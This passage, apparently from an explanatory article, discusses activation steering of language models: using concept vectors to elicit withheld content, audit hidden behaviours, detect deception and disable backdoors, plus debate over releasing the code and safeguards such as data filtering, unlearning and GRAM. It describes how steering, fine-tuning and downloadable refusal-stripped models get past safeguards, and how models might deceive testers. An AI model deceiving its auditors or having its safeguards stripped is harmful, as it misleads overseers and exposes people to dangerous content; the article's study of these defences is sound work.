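Radhakrishnan tells MIT News that the method can be used to search quickly for vulnerabilities and minimise them. The team has shown that it can find vulnerabilities, since its vectors brought out content that the models normally withhold. Using it to minimise them is still mostly a proposal. Finding that a model can be steered into an unwanted behaviour does not fix the problem, and someone who wants to exploit it may have the same access as those trying to fix it.

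Finding hidden biases takes more care than the headlines suggest. ScienceBlog reports that the team could push models towards either liberal or conservative extremes on topics such as gun control. This shows that the models can express both views, as one would expect given their training on much of the internet, but not which way they lean without steering. To find a bias, a researcher would have to give an unsteered model ordinary questions that differ only in, say, a person's nationality, and measure whether its answers or its projections on the vector change.

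Steering may be more useful for getting a model to reveal what its trainers hid. The honesty researchers also used AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours for an auditor to find. Steering the models towards honesty raised the discovery rate from about 0.4 to about 0.85. Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons also helped an auditor. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which works only if the auditor has the original.

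*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, makes the general case for audits of this kind. If a model can deceive its testers, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave later, so testers need a way to detect deception that does not rely on the model's answers. This is a sound argument for looking inside models, though FAR.AI develops such detectors itself, and the detectors also have weaknesses.

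Backdoors are a harder case. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models with a vector computed from six questions, which had worked well for detecting backdoors in earlier research at Anthropic. The vector failed, because no single push along it disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

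### Adjusting a model without retraining it

This use has the most direct evidence, including the star ratings and the C++ translations. MIT News also names "brevity" and "reasoning" as traits a developer could strengthen in the same way.

The larger plans are still proposals. UC San Diego concludes that developers could easily build the method into standard training because it takes little compute, but fast extraction doesn't show that the two work well together. The first version suggests that people may one day train models by changing activations, without the usual backward passes. Radhakrishnan also hopes for "highly specialized LLMs that are still safe to use". Showing this would require steering a model towards a speciality, then testing both its skill and its safeguards over many long conversations. The experiments on side effects give some reason to expect problems, at least with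 strong steering.

### Was it right to publish the code?

The team made its code public. According to ScienceBlog, it did so to let AI developers find and patch weaknesses before anyone exploits them. MIT News reports that the researchers illustrated the risks and cautioned against them. They also removed the personal details from the figures in the first version.

The main argument for releasing the code is that it gave attackers little they didn't already have. Turner and colleagues and Zou and colleagues had published steering methods in 2023, and difference in means takes only a few lines of code. People who wanted models without safeguards could also download them ready-made. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Some have had millions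 of downloads. Other researchers also need the code to check the results.

But publication helps developers protect only future open-weight models, and only if someone finds safeguards that hold against steering. A company can patch a model on its own servers, but outsiders cannot steer that model anyway. They can steer open-weight models, which, as the University of Oxford notes, cannot be recalled once released. Even if a developer improves the next version, people can keep using the old one.

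According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), if the builders of an open-weight model can steer it easily, so can malicious actors, and preventing this in highly capable models "remains an unsolved engineering problem". The team found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. If this holds up, it would help companies control the models they host themselves, but it would also help malicious actors steer models whose weights have been released.

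Whether to restrict open-weight models is a separate dispute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction is misdirected, because a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but a less convincing argument that they are as exposed as open-weight models, since a company can inspect fine-tuning requests, refuse them and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. It adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, and that the concern is about the highly motivated few. Code that makes steering easier matters most to people who have a motive but not much skill, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them there are.

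### Safeguards for models that anyone can change

Training a model to refuse leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who weakens the refusal can get at it. The alternative that has attracted the most interest is to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. In EleutherAI's blog post about the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers explain that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about.

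UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, reports that filtering can be over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. The figure doesn't cover steering, but the reasoning should apply even more strongly there, because fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, while a concept vector mostly brings out what is already in the model.

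Developers have started to filter data, but outsiders can't judge how well they do it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, according to UK AISI. The documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, mentions filtered data. EleutherAI points out that no provider describes its methods, how much data it removed or what effect this had.

A second approach is to try to remove the knowledge after training, known as unlearning, or to make the safeguards resistant to changes in the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) strongly recommends that developers of open-weight models invest in both, but notes that they are at an early stage. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous cybersecurity material, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Changing a model's activations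 might bring hidden knowledge back.

GRAM, a newer technique from Anthropic and AE Studio, falls between filtering and unlearning. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes it as steering hazardous knowledge into separate compartments of the model's weights during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. The tests covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and some specialised programming skills. GRAM restricted the chosen knowledge about as well as filtering did, and one training run can produce several versions of a model with different compartments removed. For example, an open release could omit the virology compartment, while approved laboratories get the full model.

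Recommendations for testing have also changed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the whole range of models that others might make from a release, not only the version they publish. It lists steering, fine-tuning and merging with other models among the changes to test for, and reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. It also calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available safeguards by the stage at which a developer can apply them, from choosing the training data to monitoring after release. One option is a staged release, which gives limited access first, while the developer can still change its mind.

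Filtering and similar methods work best for specialised knowledge that most users never need, though someone can still add that knowledge back through the prompt or a search tool. They are poorly suited to the false content that steering can produce, because a model has to learn what lies and conspiracy theories look like to recognise them.
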